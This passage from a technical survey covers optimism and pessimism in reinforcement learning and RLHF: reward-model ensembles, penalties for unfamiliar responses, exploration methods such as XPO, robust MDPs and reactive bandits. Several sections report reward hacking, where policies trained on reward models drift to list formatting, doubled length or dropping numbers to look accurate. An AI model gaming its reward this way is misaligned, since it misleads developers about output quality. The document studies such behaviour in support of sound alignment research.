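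The variance of the reward models' scores supports the hostile assumption. During PPO on noisy labels, it grew by about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean score, but by only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. Maximising the mean therefore drew the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed.

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output heads led to about the same gold score as three separate networks.

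Eisenstein and colleagues used existing human preference data and built more varied ensembles. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs (the initial training on general text). All 25 predicted held-out judgments about equally well. Yet on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of the same 16 more than half the time. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore a poor guide to how differently two reward models will steer a policy.

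On one task, summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3% of cases. Taking the mean of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%. The gold-model experiment used the less varied kind of ensemble, whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The mean did about as well as any other rule in these tests, and the minimum was worse overall. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones, though they seem to conflict. In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed only when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found the pessimistic rules slightly ahead for smaller reward models on the Reddit task, and suggest that high variance may matter more there. A penalty on disagreement probably helps most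 when much of the error differs between reward models.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

No rule for combining reward models' scores can correct an error that all the models make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble of reward models, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be wrong.

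If all ten reward models in the example gave a bad list +1, the mean, the minimum and the effective value would all be 1 for any η, because the foe cannot add a score that no model gives. A pessimist and an optimist would then make the same mistake.

Earlier work suggests this happens because ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way, although they tend to measure it well where a judgment is close. Automatic judges can miss the problem for a similar reason. Eisenstein and colleagues detected more reward hacking when they used a judge that had never seen the preference data than when they used a large reward model trained on it.

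### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

A designer can instead penalise unfamiliar responses, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. The KL penalty in RLHF does this crudely, by penalising the policy for diverging from the reference model.

That penalty can be too weak, because it is the same for moving towards a response that annotators have compared once as for one they have compared a thousand times. Suppose a good response has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with an ordinary one, which gives it a lead of about 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model, and a poor response has won its only comparison by luck. Raising the poor response's score always improves the fit to the data, so the best estimate of its lead is infinite.

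Direct preference optimization (DPO) has this weakness too. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and treats β log(π/π_ref) as the score of a response. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a poor response can mislead DPO and many related methods, even when the data cover the good responses well. Keeping the policy close to its starting point is not pessimistic enough to prevent this.

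The KL penalty can also be too strong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes PET, a method that fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic. PPO on the pessimistic reward model avoided reward hacking without a KL penalty, whereas PPO on the ordinary reward model needed one. Training without the penalty found a high-quality policy that a strong penalty would have excluded because it was far from the reference model.

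*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies pessimism to the preference comparisons. An adversary may change the probability that one response beats another, within a fixed limit ρ, and the policy maximises its worst-case win rate. The paper reports better resistance to altered preferences in small games and in language-model training, with little loss when the preferences are accurate.

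Pessimism can also be applied at inference time, when the language model is generating answers. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from each candidate's score. Curious agents receive a bonus for the same kind of error, but here it is penalized because there will be no new labels to show whether an unfamiliar response is good.

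They trained the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 candidates.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
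| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, but on the two harder ones it worked better without the reward model. Even on GSM8K, choosing the most typical answer gave nearly all of the improvement. The results therefore show that unfamiliar answers were often wrong, but they are weaker evidence that applying the penalty produces a useful corrected score.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th, and Yu and colleagues attribute the answer's high prediction error to the missing format. They describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with the number of candidates, but in their figures it falls 1.5 points from its peak.

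Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but were worse at detecting unfamiliar answers, apparently because they could predict the features of those answers too.

### When annotators can judge new responses

Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before they trained the policy. They leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep collecting labels and retraining the reward model.

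New data correct overrated responses more easily than underrated ones because the policy avoids the underrated ones, as with the arms of a bandit. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preference labels to repair a handwritten reward. The method assumes that the original reward is either right or too high. In a small grid world where the reward was too low in some places, the method still came close to the best performance but needed more labels. In another environment, a single round of labels was enough.

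Learning from labels on whatever the policy produces can be very slow. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a problem with two possible responses, where the reference model almost never gives the better one. If β is 0.01, a version of DPO that gathers new labels each round has a fixed probability of remaining well short of the best policy for about 134,000 rounds.

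Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and asks which is better. It then minimises the usual loss plus

α Σ log π(y),

where the sum runs over the responses drawn from the reference model and α is positive. The extra term lowers the probability of responses the reference model already tends to give, and so moves probability to others.

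The term is optimistic because of the score implicit in a DPO policy, β log(π/π_ref). For the best policy, this score equals a response's reward minus V, the value the policy can achieve after subtracting the KL penalty. For a given reward, if the policy assigns a lower probability to the reference model's response, V must be higher. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore favours one that implies there are better responses than the reference model's.

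The number of labels XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the good responses, rather than on the reference model's coverage, which may be far worse. However, the guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because lopsided comparisons carry little information. A response with a reward lead of 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, so annotators would need many comparisons to tell them apart. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this factor.

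The experimental evidence for XPO is weaker than the theory. Xie and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat ability, after three rounds of training with XPO, compared with 24.9 without the extra term. They warn that a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Several optimistic methods choose the reward model that maximises its fit to the labels plus α times the value of the best policy under that model. When α is positive, the second term is a bonus for reward models under which some policy would do very well. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this idea for both optimism, when new labels are available, and pessimism, when they are not. The bonus still has to favour the right responses, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*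 gives a condition for this that doesn't require estimating uncertainty directly.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses optimism in simulated robot tasks with a limited budget of preference labels. Its planner adds a bonus where its reward, dynamics or value models are uncertain. Once the budget runs out, a learned policy without that bonus takes over. *UBP2* reports success with fewer interactions than other methods on most tasks, although the labels came from the simulator's true reward rather than from people.

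The ten reward models illustrate why the sign of η should depend on the supply of new labels. At η = +1 the disputed response is worth 0.81, so an optimist would try it before a response that all ten models score at 0.7. If annotators then agree with the two low scores, retraining lowers the response's score, and the mistake has used a few comparisons. If developers instead stop updating the reward model and release the policy, users receive the bad response and its score never changes. Optimism is therefore reasonable when new labels will cover the responses that the policy favours and will change the reward model before anyone relies on the policy, but otherwise developers need pessimism.

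The labels must also be able to reveal the error. If annotators themselves prefer a long, confident answer to a correct one, their labels on more such answers will only make the reward model more certain of the wrong score.

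## Planning for the worst when deployment may differ from training

A confidence set shrinks as data accumulate, but only around the environment that produced the data. Suppose a designer trains a robot in a simulator. A fast way of picking up a part succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts, and a slow way is known to succeed in 80% of real ones. After 100 simulated attempts, the confidence interval for the fast way has a half-width of 0.14, so a pessimist rates it at 0.76 and chooses the slow way. By 185 attempts the half-width is below 0.10, and the pessimist switches to the fast way. A million attempts reduce the half-width to 0.001, but the designer still cannot tell from them how well the grip holds if real parts are oilier than simulated ones.

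An ambiguity set is meant to cover such differences. It contains the models the designer wants to be protected against, and it need not shrink as data accumulates. If the designer allows for a real success rate up to 0.15 below the simulated one, the fast way is worth 0.75 in the worst case, and the slow way is better no matter how many simulations are run. The slow way becomes the better choice once the allowed error exceeds 0.10.

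An agent with limited data needs both allowances, and *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) turns this principle into a general method. With 1,000 simulated attempts and an allowed error of 0.08, the fast way is worth 0.90 − 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.78, so the slow way wins. With a million attempts, the fast way is worth 0.82 and wins. Over several steps, the two allowances can't simply be added. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) points out that the worst-case value depends on the estimated probabilities in a highly nonlinear way, so the usual offline penalty no longer applies.

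### From Wald to robust control

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald treated decision making as a game against Nature and proposed choosing the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. For payoffs instead of losses, this is the maximin rule. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a similar rule, maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

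Their theory fits a common preference that no single probability can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If they think red makes up between 40% and 60% of the second urn, a bet that pays 1 is worth 0.5 to them on the first urn and only 0.4 on the second, for either colour.

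Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the set of priors as part of a person's preferences and leave open where it comes from. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) constructs a set by starting from a single approximating model and adding every model within a fixed KL divergence of it. The decision maker then plays against a "malevolent" agent who picks the worst model in the set.

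Hansen and colleagues also explain how a decision maker's doubt can survive any amount of data. Under some conditions, beliefs eventually merge with the model that generates the data. They prevent this by discounting later divergence, so the set can include models that only an infinite record would rule out. For example, a model with a small constant error in a growth rate can stay in the set forever.

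A simulator gives more reason for doubt than an economist's data do. Those data come from the economy itself, so any error they don't reveal is probably small, but simulated data could fail to reveal a very large one.

### The robust Bellman equation

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces worst-case planning for MDPs back to 1973, although it became an active field only in the mid-2000s. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the papers that later work usually cites in 2005. A robust MDP has the usual states, actions and rewards, but replaces the transition probabilities with a set 𝒫 of possible ones. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over 𝒫. In the standard version, the value of a state satisfies

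V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s,a) contains the allowed probabilities for the next state after action a in state s. This is the ordinary equation for a state's value with an adversary's choice added at each step.

In the earlier example, UCRL2's friendly model raised an action's value from 7 to 8 by moving 0.1 of the probability to a better state. An adversary that moves the same amount the other way lowers the value to 6, and this penalty doesn't shrink as the agent gathers more data. According to *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Iyengar found that robust planning takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning.

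If 𝒫 contains the true model, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case value on average. When 𝒫 is a 95% confidence set, this guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. If a designer chooses 𝒫 by judgment instead, the guarantee depends on whether the designer included the true model.

### Why the adversary gets a separate choice in every state

The equation relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities for each state and action independently. The name comes from the rectangle, where any allowed x can go with any allowed y. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the 2005 papers with showing that, under this assumption, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state.

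A weaker version, s-rectangularity, still lets the adversary choose separately for each state, but the designer can restrict its choices jointly across the actions within a state. In the earlier example of two corridors, flipping a coin guaranteed 0.5 because only one corridor was blocked. An adversary that chooses separately for each action could block both, but s-rectangularity lets the designer rule this out. The best policy may then have to randomise.

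Grand-Clément analyses a repeated version of this choice, in which the agent returns to the junction after every trip. If the same corridor is always blocked, one trip reveals which. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and two steps per round trip, an agent that remembers the answer guarantees itself 4.29, compared with 2.37 for flipping a coin each time. If the designer adds a model in which a random corridor is blocked on every trip, memory is useless in that model and the best guarantee falls to 2.37. Adding the models between a set's extremes makes the mathematics easier, but can remove the benefit of learning after deployment.

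If a set has no rectangular structure, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. Grand-Clément gives a proof that we can picture as a map of towns joined by one-way roads:

1. The agent earns a reward only in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and wants to keep the agent away from home.
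2. One constraint links the towns. The probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those of the roads out of it do.
3. Under this constraint, the adversary does best with a tour that visits every town once before returning home, if the roads allow one.
4. An efficient way of finding the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

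Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give another proof of hardness and note that rectangular sets have a reputation for being too conservative. Suppose a robot must succeed at all ten steps of a task, and each step succeeds with probability 0.90 in the simulator but perhaps only 0.75 in reality.

| Steps that can fall to 0.75 | Worst-case chance of finishing the task |
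|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| One | 0.29 |
| Two | 0.24 |
| Three | 0.20 |
| All ten | 0.056 |

The last row shows the result for a rectangular set. An agent using this set would prefer another plan with only a 15% chance of success, even though the ten-step plan is better if at most three steps go wrong.

Whether the last row is too pessimistic depends on what causes the errors. Ten unrelated faults in one run are very unlikely, but if every step relies on the same wrong estimate of friction, all ten steps could easily go wrong together.

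A common cause can also make the rectangular worst case impossible. Suppose a task requires gripping a part and then sliding it, and each step succeeds with probability 0.80 in the simulator. Lower friction than expected reduces the chance of gripping the part and raises the chance of sliding it, by up to 0.15 each, and higher friction does the opposite. A rectangular adversary lowers both probabilities, which puts the chance of completing the task at 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. No single level of friction can lower both, so the true worst case is 0.65 × 0.95, or 0.62.

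### Limiting the adversary

One remedy is to limit how often the adversary can interfere. Grand-Clément describes a model called Lightning Does not Strike Twice, in which the transition probabilities can depart from the expected ones at most k times in a run. A Bellman equation still works because the agent's state includes the number of departures so far. With k = 1, the ten-step plan keeps its value of 0.29.

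However, the agent has to know when a departure has occurred. A robot that drops a part usually can't tell whether this was an ordinary failure, which happens 10% of the time, or a sign that the failure probability has changed. A generalisation called k-rectangularity has the same limitation, and it can require a very large number of extra states.

Another kind of coupled set builds every transition from a few shared factors, whose values the adversary chooses. When the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the problem is easy to solve, but Grand-Clément proves that the worst case is then the same as for the larger rectangular set. This is because each factor has one value that is worst in every state, so the adversary gains nothing from choosing separately for each one. Coupling reduces the pessimism only when the adversary would benefit from conflicting choices, as with gripping and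 sliding.

Designers can also replace the limit on the foe's changes with a penalty for making them, as in the game that led to the effective value. With η = −1, the ten-step plan is worth 0.25. The foe lowers the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.87 at the first step but to 0.77 at the last, because a late failure wastes more progress. It doesn't lower every step to 0.75, because that would reduce the plan's chance of success by 0.29 but carry a penalty of 0.35. The designer still has to choose η, and a sufficiently negative value would bring back the extreme case.

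### Choosing the set and paying for it

Ou and Bi divide ambiguity sets into three groups. Parametric sets let particular quantities, such as friction or mass, vary. Moment-based sets restrict features like the mean and variance. Discrepancy-based sets include every distribution within some distance of the expected one.

The choice of distance determines whether the set can include events that are impossible in the simulator, such as a snapped cable. KL divergence excludes them, but total variation, which measures how much probability moves from some outcomes to others, allows them.

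Choosing the size is harder. Hansen and colleagues mention a calibration that includes only models that would be hard to distinguish statistically from the approximating model. This requires data from the environment where the agent will act. A hundred real attempts at the fast way of picking up a part would narrow the estimate of its success rate to within 0.14, which no number of simulations can do. Without such data, designers rely on judgment. *HyperSim* (2026), which presents a method for moving robot policies from simulation to hardware, reports that choosing the ranges often takes expertise and tedious trial and error.

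A set that is too large makes the agent give up reward in ordinary conditions, a loss known as the price of robustness. With an allowed error of 0.15, the robot uses the slow way. This loses 0.10 per attempt if the simulator is right and gains 0.05 if the real success rate is 0.75. If those are the only two possibilities, the slow way is better on average only when the probability of the 0.75 rate is above two thirds. A designer who thinks that rate is less likely needs another reason for caution, such as the damage a failed attempt would do.

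The value of caution can depend on how much data a learner has. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares methods for controlling a linear system with unknown parameters. Robust control needs less data to keep the system stable than a method that trusts the best estimate of those parameters. With more data, the upper bound on its error falls at the same 1/N rate as the other methods' bounds, where N is the number of samples, but stays larger by a factor that depends on the system. Because these are only upper bounds, they suggest but don't prove that robust control continues to perform worse as data grows.

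### Transfer from simulation

Robotics teams often train an agent on a set of simulators without planning for the worst of them. In domain randomisation, they randomly vary quantities such as friction, mass and lighting during training, and the agent maximises its average reward. If the fast way's real success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.75 and 0.90, its average is 0.825. An agent trained by domain randomisation therefore picks the fast way, whereas one that plans for the worst picks the slow way.

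Averaging can also make a policy too cautious if the range is wide. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) says that teams have moved away from domain randomisation for this reason, and now focus more on measuring the robot and matching one trusted simulator to it. Domain randomisation is still used, however. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) tests policies across 4,096 randomised simulations and then on a real robot. Success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the robot. Several of the methods compared did well in simulation but transferred unreliably, while policies that transferred well often had higher success rates on the robot than in the simulations.

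Two recent results suggest that it helps more to find out how reality differs than to widen the range:

- *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates training data aimed at failures that a robot has already had. This led to an average success rate of 86%, compared with 48% for randomising objects and environments without a target. The gap grew with the difficulty of the task, from 90% against 59% with three objects to 82% against 36% with seven. Each figure comes from 100 trials.
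- *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a project that trained robots on a mixture of simulated data and real demonstrations. Average success on six real tasks rose from 45% to 83%.

Neither result comes from testing an agent that plans for the worst model in a set, so they can't show whether worst-case planning would have done even better. They do show the value of information that an ambiguity set lacks. The survey adds that adapting the range of simulator settings protects a robot only against changes in the quantities the designers chose to vary. For example, a robot trained under every kind of lighting can still fail because its motors respond late.

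*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, the known bounds on how much performance domain randomisation loses in the real world assume a finite number of possible actions. These bounds therefore offer limited help with most robots, which choose from a continuous range of forces or speeds.

### Exploring for a policy that plans for the worst

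A designer may not know the training environment well enough to write down an ambiguity set around it. The agent then has to explore that environment while learning a policy for a worse one. This requires optimism and pessimism in the same equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + min over p near p̂ of Σ p(s′) V(s′) + b(s,a) ].

The minimum accounts for the ways deployment may differ from training, and the bonus b accounts for what the agent hasn't yet learned about the training environment. More data shrinks the bonus but doesn't reduce how much the adversary is allowed to change the environment.

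In the part-picking example with an allowed error of 0.15, the agent scores the fast way at 0.75 plus a half-width. After ten attempts the score is 1.18, so the agent keeps trying it. After about 740 attempts the score drops below 0.80, and the agent settles on the slow way even though the fast way earns more in the simulator. Researchers therefore evaluate such agents by robust regret, which compares worst-case values. In this example, each fast attempt adds 0.05 to the robust regret.

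The main difficulty is that events that matter in the worst case may be rare in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, call this the information deficit. Earlier work measures it by the ratio of how often an agent visits a state under the worst-case model to how often it does so in training. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) gives a regret bound whose main term grows with the square root of the largest such ratio, so a ratio of 100 makes that term ten times larger than a ratio of 1 would.

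The severity of the deficit depends on the shape of the set. Suppose a robot skids in one of every 10,000 simulated runs. Ghosh and colleagues use sets based on KL divergence and on χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. A χ² limit of 1 lets the adversary raise the chance of a skid to about 1%. A million runs include about 100 skids, enough to estimate the robot's success rate after a skid to within about 0.05. Since only 1% of worst-case runs involve a skid, that uncertainty adds an error of about 0.0005 to the overall estimate, about the same as the error in an ordinary average over a million runs.

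With total variation, the adversary can raise the chance of a skid by a fixed amount, say 0.1, however rare skids are in training. The same uncertainty then adds an error of about 0.005. If the simulator never produces a skid, the agent can't learn what to do after one. Earlier methods for total variation sets avoid the problem by assuming, for example, a known failure state, which makes the worst case predictable.

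For χ² sets, Ghosh and colleagues prove a regret bound that doesn't depend on how often the training environment visits the states that matter. Ignoring logarithms, it is

√( H⁴ (1 + σ) S A K )

for S states, A actions, K episodes of length H and a set of size σ. For KL sets, the number of samples their method needs contains the factor exp(2H²). This is about 66 million for three steps and a number with 87 digits for ten, so the KL guarantee has no practical use except for very short tasks.

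They describe the χ² result as nearly optimal because they derive a lower limit of the same form for any method. But when σ is 0, the set contains only the training environment, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Their lower limit then grows as √(H⁴SAK), while the regret they cite for UCB-VI grows only as √(H³SAK). No method can beat a valid lower limit, so theirs can't hold as stated when σ is 0, and it may be too high for small sets.

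In tests on a gambling game and on crossing a slippery frozen lake, the method had lower robust regret than UCB-VI and an earlier robust method. Its lead over UCB-VI grew with the length of the task, but UCB-VI is a weak comparison because it isn't designed to do well in the worst case. Both problems are also small enough to list every state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies the same goal for agents that have to approximate their value functions.

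Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) object that ambiguity sets require a known model and a real environment close to it. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, they replace the set with an explicit adversary whose actions help determine the next state. In each episode, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case under the most favourable plausible dynamics, subject to a safety constraint. The adversary then chooses the most damaging policy in response, under the least favourable dynamics, and the two policies play against each other in the training environment.

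The agent gathers data in the situations an adversary would force on it, instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. The regret bound grows as √T over T episodes, apart from a term for how hard the dynamics are to learn, but it also has factors exponential in episode length. The method also requires a training environment where someone can safely play the adversary. One example is a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive move may provoke another driver to block it and a hesitant move may encourage drivers to close the gap. A fixed ambiguity set can't represent those drivers, because their behaviour depends on the car's policy.

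## Testing whether the environment reacts to the agent

Drivers in a busy lane respond to how a car merges, so the car faces a real second player. Its environment is reactive, meaning that payoffs depend on the agent's strategy as well as the action it takes. An agent can sometimes tell from its own payoffs whether its environment is reactive and, if so, whether the environment helps or harms it. It can then estimate the attitude parameter η instead of assuming a value.

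### Four bandits that look alike

Ortega and Legg illustrate the problem with four two-armed bandits. In every round, the bandit secretly places a reward of 1 behind one arm, and the agent collects it by picking that arm. By default, the bandit chooses the first arm 40% of the time and the second 60%. It shifts these probabilities in response to the agent's strategy, according to its η, but it can't respond to the result of any coin the agent flips.

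The agent plays each bandit for 1,000 rounds in two ways. It either flips a fair coin every round to choose an arm, or pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second 500 times. Both strategies pull each arm about half the time, so they should earn the same if payoffs depend only on the arm. The table gives the expected average payoffs.

| Bandit | η | Coin flips | First arm, 500 times | Second arm, 500 times | Fixed rule overall |
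|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hostile | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very hostile | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When the agent is certain to pull the first arm, a friendly bandit with η = 1 multiplies that arm's probability of 0.4 by e and rescales, giving 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6), or about 0.64. When the agent chooses an arm by flipping a coin, both placements are worth 0.5 to the agent, so each bandit keeps its default and all four look the same.

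Each round has exactly one reward, so the two arms' average payoffs under the fixed rule should add up to 1 if the bandit ignores the agent's strategy. They add up to about 1.4 for the friendly bandit, 0.6 for the hostile one and 0.3 for the very hostile one.

### Turning the example into a test

The same comparison works when the agent knows nothing about the bandit's default. The agent plays two strategies that use each action equally often but differ in how predictable they are, and compares their average payoffs. The environment is probably friendly if predictability raises the average, and probably hostile if it lowers it.

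A strong reaction is easy to detect. With about 70 rounds of each strategy, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the hostile bandit with η = −1 four times out of five. At η = −0.1, the strategies' payoffs differ by only 0.024, so the agent needs about 6,700 rounds of each. By playing predictably during the test, the agent loses about 16 rewards in the first case and 160 in the second, so the weaker bandit causes a larger total loss even though it does less harm per round.

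Ortega and Legg suggest another test, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The agent estimates

I(π; z | x),

the information that its strategy π carries about the environment's move z once its own action x is known. In an environment that doesn't react, the strategy can affect the outcome only through the action, so this quantity is zero. A positive value means that the environment has some access to the agent's private strategy.

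Suppose the agent flips coins in half of the rounds and spends a quarter of all rounds on each arm. The information is then about 0.04 bits per round for both the bandit with η = −1 and the one with η = 1. The measure detects a reaction but can't show whether it is friendly or hostile, so the agent still has to look at the payoffs. The measure's advantage is that it can also detect reactions that leave the average payoff unchanged, such as when a bandit makes the payoffs of a predictable agent more variable.

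Estimates of mutual information are never negative, so chance alone produces a small positive value. Over 1,000 rounds, an indifferent bandit would give an estimate of about 0.0014 bits on average. The true value for η = −0.1 is only about 0.0004 bits, so the agent couldn't tell this bandit from an indifferent one.

More data doesn't help if the environment is changing for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose an indifferent bandit places every reward behind the second arm for 500 rounds and behind the first arm for the next 500. The fixed rule would earn nothing and coin flips would earn 0.50, so the bandit would look extremely hostile. Ortega and Legg warn that learning an environment's attitude from past rounds requires extra assumptions, such as stationarity, meaning that the environment's behaviour doesn't drift.

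An agent can reduce the risk by alternating between the strategies in many short blocks, in random order. But each block has to be long enough for the environment to react to the change. If the agent picks a strategy at random every round, and the environment can respond only to past actions, the agent is in effect following a single random mixture of the strategies, so the test can't show whether the environment reacts differently to each one.

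The test also detects only reactions to the kind of predictability that the agent varies. Strictly alternating between the arms is predictable, but a bandit that only counts how often the agent pulls each arm would respond the same way to alternation and to coin flipping. An agent that tested only alternation would conclude that this bandit is indifferent, although the bandit could exploit an agent that favoured one arm.

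A deliberate opponent can also conceal its reaction. If it recognises the test, it can place rewards 40/60 until the test is over and exploit the agent afterwards. Random tests that look like ordinary play make this harder, because the opponent has to avoid exploiting a predictable agent much of the time to stay hidden. But they offer little protection against an opponent that waits for one round worth more than all the others combined.

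### Learning the attitude while playing

An agent can sometimes infer η as it plays, without a separate test phase. Ortega and colleagues do this with Thompson sampling in *Reactive bandits with attitude* (2015). *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) traces the method to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In the usual form of Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

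For a reactive bandit, the distribution covers both η and the bandit's default behaviour. In each round the agent samples an η and a default behaviour from its beliefs, plays the best reply to that bandit, and updates its beliefs with the result. The poster by Ortega and colleagues that reported UCB1's failure to settle on the best mixture also reports that this agent learned the true η very quickly and that its mixed strategy converged to the best one.

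In the two-armed bandits, evidence can build up quickly. Suppose an agent knows the default of 40/60 and thinks η is equally likely to be 1 or −1. It pulls the first arm ten times, openly, and gets six rewards. Each reward is about 3.3 times as likely from the friend as from the foe, and each miss is about 2.3 times as likely from the foe, so the odds are about 47 to 1 in favour of the friend.

If the agent had flipped coins, both hypotheses would have predicted the same placements, and the odds would still be even after 10,000 rounds. Coin flipping protects this agent from any foe, but the agent learns nothing about η from it. A cautious agent can therefore keep protecting itself from a friend indefinitely, much as a pessimist never returns to an arm it has underrated. Thompson sampling avoids this because the agent sometimes draws a positive η while a friend remains plausible. It then plays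 predictably, which produces evidence about η.

This works only if the agent's models include the true one. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) argues that nothing fundamental changes when the environment adapts, provided that the agent has a model of how it adapts. The convergence result it cites assumes that one of the agent's models describes the environment perfectly and that the agent can recover from the actions it tries. A model with one fixed η doesn't fit an opponent that hides its reaction at first and exploits the agent later. The agent would become confident that η is near zero just before the opponent began to exploit it.

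### Friends and foes over several steps

Michael Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q-learning (2001) applies the two attitudes to games that last for many steps. The agent learns Q(s,a,b), the value of taking action a in state s while the other player takes action b. Someone has to tell the agent in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe, and it then values the state accordingly:

- with a friend, V(s) = max over a and b of Q(s,a,b);
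- with a foe, V(s) = max over π of min over b of Σ π(a) Q(s,a,b).

With a friend, the agent assumes that both players will choose the best pair of actions. With a foe, it chooses the mixture of its own actions that does best in the worst case. If the other player can place the reward behind either of two arms, the game is worth 1 with a friend and 0.5 with a foe.

In this game, an agent can lose 0.5 in reward by mistaking a foe for a friend or a friend for a foe. If it treats a foe as a friend, it keeps pulling one arm and can earn nothing, when choosing arms by coin flip would have earned 0.5 on average. If it treats a friend as a foe, it chooses by coin flip and earns 0.5 on average, when it could have earned 1. Even an agent that correctly identifies a friend can earn nothing, because both arms are equally good meeting places and the two may pick different ones.

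*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which the environment can place a reward based on the agent's past choices. The agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. The agent does best by sticking to one box with the friend, randomising against the foe, and treating the white room as an ordinary bandit problem.

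Two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, trained for a million steps in each room. Both did well with the friend. Against the foe, Rainbow learned to walk into a wall and wait for one of its occasional random exploratory moves to take it left or right. This worked as a way to choose a side at random while Rainbow explored often. By the end of training, only 1% of its moves were random. If those moves were spread evenly over four directions, a sideways move came about once in 200 steps, twice the 100-step limit on an episode. A2C learned a policy that was itself random and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms.

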